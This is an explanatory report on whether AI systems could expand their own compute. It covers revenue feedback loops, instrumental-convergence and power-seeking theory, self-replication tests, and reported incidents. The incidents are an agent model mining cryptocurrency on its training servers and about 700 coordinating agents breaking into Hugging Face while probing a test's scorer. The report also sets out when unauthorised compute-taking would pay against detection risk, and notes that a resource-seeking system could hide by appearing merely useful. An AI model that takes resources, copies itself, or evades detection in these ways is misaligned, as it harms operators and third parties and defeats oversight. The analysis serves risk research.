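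Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would raise economic growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it on its own. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops outside software may take 5 to 20 years, compared with months for software.

### How construction delays limit the revenue loop

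AI companies can already turn revenue into more compute by paying people to build it. Suppose each dollar's worth of compute earns m dollars a year after running costs, the owner reinvests everything, and chips never wear out. If new compute came into service immediately, the total would grow at rate m. But if it takes D years, the compute that starts work today was paid for by a fleet that was smaller by a factor of e^(gD), where g is the growth rate. Growth therefore settles at the rate that satisfies

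g = m × e^(−gD)

| Delay | Doubling time at $1 a year | At $2 a year | At $10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 4 months | under 1 month |
| 2 years | 20 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 4 years | 28 months | 21 months | 12 months |

Earning ten times as much makes compute grow ten times as fast if there is no delay, but only a little over twice as fast if the delay is four years. Shortening the delay can speed up growth as much as a large rise in income. At an income of $1 a year, cutting the delay from four years to two has the same effect as raising income to about $2.35.

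The $1 column roughly matches a leading company today, since a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $27 billion and can bring in tens of billions a year before running costs. With a two-year delay, compute would then double every 20 months, but the world's AI computing capacity is doubling about every seven months. Much of the difference comes from outside investors, who pay for chips and buildings before the revenue arrives. Growth would slow considerably if companies had to rely on their own income.

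*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines research and economic feedback in one model. Growth can become explosive even if neither feedback is strong enough alone, as long as together they overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so factories ordered after the automation began would contribute only near the end of those six years.

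## Whether an AI system could expand its own resources

In the feedback loops of the previous section, people at companies still collect the revenue, order the chips and choose which systems run on them. An AI system might also try to get more compute itself, with or without its operators' permission. Several researchers argued long before today's systems existed that a capable system would have a reason to do so whatever its goal.

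### Why almost any goal might call for more resources

AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that AI systems would tend to seek more resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to resist being turned off, because it can't play chess once it is off. Omohundro also expected it to copy itself to other machines and steal resources. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them.

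Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, combined two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, including self-preservation and more resources. The whole argument then has four steps:

- The system chooses actions that serve some goal.
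- That goal could be almost anything, and need not include what people care about.
- More resources would make most goals easier to reach.
- The system will therefore try to get more resources, even at other people's expense.

An AI system with a modest goal might still seek more resources. In a note to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps checking if it has nothing better to do and gives up nothing to get the resources.

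Later researchers tried to prove parts of this. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an early model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe and adds up the value it gets from each. The agent is willing to drain a region it doesn't care about, and prefers to do so if the resources would produce more value elsewhere.

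The best-known result comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their agent moves between states and collects a reward in each, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state as

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best value the agent can reach from the state − reward in the state itself)

The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so its power is 1/2. A room from which the agent can move to any of n final states, and then stay there, has power n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two final states and 0.91 for ten. With ten, shutdown has only a 1 in 11 chance of having a higher reward than every final state the agent could reach from the room.

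The theorem doesn't depend on any particular distribution of rewards. If we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many shuffles favour the action that leads to more options as favour the one that leads to fewer. The theorem covers only actions that open up states the agent couldn't otherwise reach, so it doesn't directly apply to a reversible choice such as renting a machine and later returning it.

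Turner and colleagues proved a result about keeping options open, and shutdown is the extreme case of losing options. They conjectured, but did not prove, that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense if they value the distant future almost as much as the present.

### Objections and replies

Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these arguments treat AI systems as if they had goals and optimised for them, which may not be true. Gallow similarly points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that plenty of technology performs tasks without wanting anything. Omohundro had given a reason to expect AI systems to have goals, which is that inconsistent preferences waste energy. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will waste energy driving in circles. A system that can modify itself therefore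 has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and would end up acting as if it were maximising a single measure of value.

We can identify a pressure towards consistent goals from that argument, but not how much it has shaped any trained language model. A perfectly consistent system could also strongly value leaving other people's computers alone.

Whether an AI system would expand its own resources depends on how its designers choose and train it. Shuffling the values that a reward function assigns to outcomes produces many harmful alternatives, but Thorstad argues that this doesn't make any of them likely. He uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street and disvalues robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

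People who worry about power-seeking reply that training often produces the wrong goal. Thorstad gives several of their examples, including an agent that was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He responds that these were simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do with real tools after long training on a task.

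Thorstad also tests the theorem with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with many harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different sheep. With ten sheep states and a room with two final states, the highest reward has a 10 in 12 chance of being in a sheep state. By the same reasoning, most agents would then choose to count sheep forever. If a clever agent would instead see that the sheep states are much alike, then the number of states doesn't predict its choice, and the case for expecting it to avoid shutdown loses its support too.

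Gallow focuses on whether an agent would actually try to get resources that are useful to it. A billion dollars would help him reach his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because the effort would outweigh the benefit. An agent that wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by gathering resources first.

He then asks which choices a superintelligent agent would make if its desires were random. Between any two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it leans towards actions with predictable results, because the spread of an action's expected value is proportional to

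√(sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes)

This is 1 for an action with a certain outcome and 1/2 for one with four equally likely outcomes. If the agent's random desires follow a bell curve and it chooses between one certain action and two of the uncertain kind, it picks the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Gallow also finds that the agent is biased towards keeping its present desires and towards actions that lead to more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

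An option that leads to more choices can also carry a higher risk of death. In one of his examples, a safe option ends the game, while Russian roulette leads to another decision if the agent survives. An agent with random desires will often prefer the roulette.

These results depend on how Gallow samples the agent's desires. He assigns each possible world a value independently, even when two worlds differ only in how the agent reached the same result. But an agent that cares only about proving a theorem would value all worlds with a proof equally. Extra compute is then worth having whenever it makes a proof more likely and the agent doesn't have to give up anything it values. Gallow objects to assuming that agents have such goals, since a real agent might also care about how it spends its time. But companies train agents to complete tasks, so people know something about what those agents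 are likely to pursue. The argument that an agent would want more compute then depends on the goals that training produces, rather than applying to almost any goal.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends his theory from perfectly optimal agents to trained ones. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that the argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. It considers accounts based on raising the goal's probability and accounts based on fit.

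Thorstad's conclusion is about catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of control. Many people want more money, few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument that AI will lead to catastrophe depends on systems that resemble the last group. His objections leave open the much weaker claim that a system might take some computing time without permission.

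### When extra compute is worth the risk

Suppose an agent cares only about finishing its task. It succeeds with probability p on its present compute and would succeed with probability P on more. If it tries to get more without permission, there is a chance q that its operators notice and stop it, in which case it fails. The attempt pays only if

(1 − q) × P > p, or q < 1 − p/P

| Success now | Success with more compute | Highest risk worth taking |
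|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |
| 10% | 40% | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | none |

An agent that is already doing well has little to gain and a lot to lose by seeking more compute. This is also true of Bostrom's paperclip maker, which keeps checking its work only while doing so carries no risk. An agent that is failing has a much stronger incentive, but only if a shortage of compute is the reason it is failing. More compute would not help an agent that is stuck on a bad plan or whose capabilities no longer improve with compute.

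The calculation leaves out the time an attempt takes and any value the agent places on following rules, both of which lower the acceptable risk. Asking for more compute may carry almost no risk, which would make it better than taking the compute whenever the operators are likely to agree.

The gain also depends on what the agent would do with the chips. Returns diminish on harder tasks. In AISI's cyber tests, tasks ten times as long needed about 35 times the budget. A thousand chips also wouldn't make one chain of reasoning much faster, since the example model in the section on hardware ran fastest on twelve.

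Running more copies of an AI system is the easiest use for extra chips, and it suits goals that can be split into many separate pieces. More copies can always help someone who wants as many digits of π or as much money as possible, but not always someone who wants one difficult program repaired. The resource argument is therefore most persuasive for open-ended goals, while most of the work that companies now give to agents has a definite end point.

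### Limits on a single system

To run elsewhere, an agent would need access to its own parameters, which its developer normally keeps on protected machines, and hardware with enough memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters take up 800 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80, so the parameters alone fill ten chips. H100s usually come in machines of eight, so the model needs two machines to hold its parameters, plus memory for the text it is working on. An ordinary laptop can't run it at a useful speed.

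Renting those machines requires an account and a way to pay. Many providers check a customer's identity, limit how much a new customer can rent, and review requests for more. They also keep usage and billing records. A person can lend an agent an account, but that person becomes responsible for the bill.

At larger scales, money matters more than any of these checks. An agent renting 1,000 H100s at an assumed price of $2 an hour each would pay $48,000 a day, or $17.5 million a year. At Colossus 1's ratio of chips to power, the chips would need about 1.4 megawatts, as much as nearly 1,200 American households. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $3,300 a day, or 7% of the rent. The provider has already arranged the electricity, so it does not stop a system of this size.

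A thousand chips is a lot for one customer but very little compared with what AI companies have. Colossus 2 has 1,100 times the computing capacity of a thousand chips but draws only about 680 times the power, because its chips are more efficient. Based on the agent benchmark described earlier, 1,000 H200s, which have more memory than H100s, could run about 1,400 DeepSeek agents at once. Li and Bye's lowest estimate for all the world's chips, running the best models, is 33 million agents.

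The gap is also widening. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. The average increase was about 1,000 a day, which is the size of this agent's whole fleet.

An agent could try to pay for growth out of its earnings. If every dollar spent on renting chips brought in $1.20 within a month, and the agent spent all of it on renting more, its fleet would grow 20% a month. If each dollar brought in only 90 cents, the fleet would shrink. At 20% a month, the fleet would grow from 1,000 chips to Colossus 2's present capacity in just over three years. By then the record capacity, if it kept doubling every seven months, would be 45 times higher, and the agent would need about seven years in total to catch up with it.

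Steady 20% growth is also unrealistic. The agent would have to compete for customers with companies that have better models, newer chips and lower costs. Eventually it would need more chips than are available to rent.

| H100s | Power | What limits growth at this scale |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Access to the model, memory, an account |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Rent, identity checks, quotas, monitoring |
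| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Chip orders, buildings, a power supply |
| 1.1 million | 1.5 gigawatts | Power plants, factories, tens of billions of dollars |

Identity checks and quotas can stop a small fleet from forming, but they matter less once a customer has passed them. Anyone who wants 100,000 chips, however intelligent, must wait for buildings and power, delays that hardly affect someone renting 16. A site of that size also needs contracts, construction workers and permits, and is large enough to show up in satellite images.

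A few dozen copies of a capable model, using far less computing power than Colossus 2 has, could do serious damage to computer systems. Limits on chips and power wouldn't prevent this. At that scale, protection depends on controlling access to the model and noticing unusual use of machines.

### Tests of self-replication

*RepliBench*, which UK AISI published in 2025, tests whether a model can do the separate parts of copying itself: obtaining resources, getting model parameters, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there. The paper lists 86 tasks in 20 families, but AISI's post about *RepliBench* reports 65.

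Researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models could start machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model parameters out of systems with simple protections. They struggled with two of the limits that matter most at small scale, which are passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

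Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AISI had seen AI models' self-replication skills improve quickly. According to AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, models' success rate on its tests of these skills rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

A 60% success rate on the tests doesn't mean a 60% chance of replication. If an agent had to complete four steps in a row, with an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed 13% of the time. Its chance could be much higher if it could retry failed steps, or much lower if one step, such as an identity check, almost always failed. AISI ran the tests in controlled settings, where nobody was trying to find and stop the agent. The tests measure whether a model can replicate when told to, not whether it would try on its own. The figures predate the leading models of 2026, so they are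 probably too low for current systems.

### Two incidents from outside the tests

The closest case to an AI system taking resources for itself involves ROME, an agent model trained at Alibaba. In their technical paper, its developers reported that network alerts led them to unexpected activity on their training servers. During reinforcement learning, the model had used some of the chips to mine cryptocurrency (earn digital money by doing computation). The developers wrote that no prompt had asked for this, and that it had slowed training and raised costs.

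This fits the argument's prediction that a system may acquire resources nobody asked it to get. But the model used chips its developers had already given it, so it redirected compute without adding any. The report also doesn't establish what the money was for, or whether the model had any use for it. Training rewards a model for whatever accompanies success, and text about cryptocurrency mining is common online, so the model could have started mining by chance, without a lasting goal. Outsiders would need the full training records to tell these explanations apart.

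The other, larger incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and published its account in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, and apparently not to steal the answers or gain computing resources. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can coordinate and go far beyond what their operators allowed, but poor evidence that they seek compute. It does support a broader version of the argument, since the agents broke into another company's systems as a means to something else. They were after information, probably because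 they lacked it, whereas OpenAI had already given them enough compute to run 1,200 agents, close to the 1,400 that a thousand H200s could run in the benchmark.

These cases seem to weaken Thorstad's point about moral understanding, because a model that can explain why hacking a company is wrong may still hack one during a long task. But neither case comes close to the permanent disempowerment of humanity that he was writing about.

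### Expansion with permission

There is far more evidence of AI systems gaining compute because people found them useful. OpenAI's median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October. At that rate, 20 researchers would spend as much per day as it would cost to rent 1,000 H100s at the assumed price. The comparison is rough, but it shows that the hypothetical runaway fleet is small next to ordinary use at one company.

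| | With permission | Without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Company spending, new data centres | Controlled tests, a few incidents |
| Who pays | Operators and customers | The agent, or a victim |
| Largest documented scale | Hundreds of thousands of chips at one site | Part of one company's training servers |
| What usually stops it | Budget, chip supply, power | Detection, access controls, payment |

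The comparison is biased because companies announce their data centres, while those responsible for unauthorised use would hide it. A small diversion of compute could go unnoticed, but a large one would be harder to miss because it would take chips away from paying customers or training runs.

When people allow an AI system to gain resources, its growth reveals little about its goals. A system seeking more compute for its own purposes would do well to be useful and wait for people to supply it, just as Omohundro's chess robot would not need to steal a computer if its owner kept buying it better ones. From the outside, that system would look the same as one that aimed only to do its job.

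Companies can also blur the difference between the two routes. If a company lets an agent rent machines within a budget, the agent no longer has to pass an identity check or find its own money. Its limits are then the size of the budget and how carefully someone checks its purchases.
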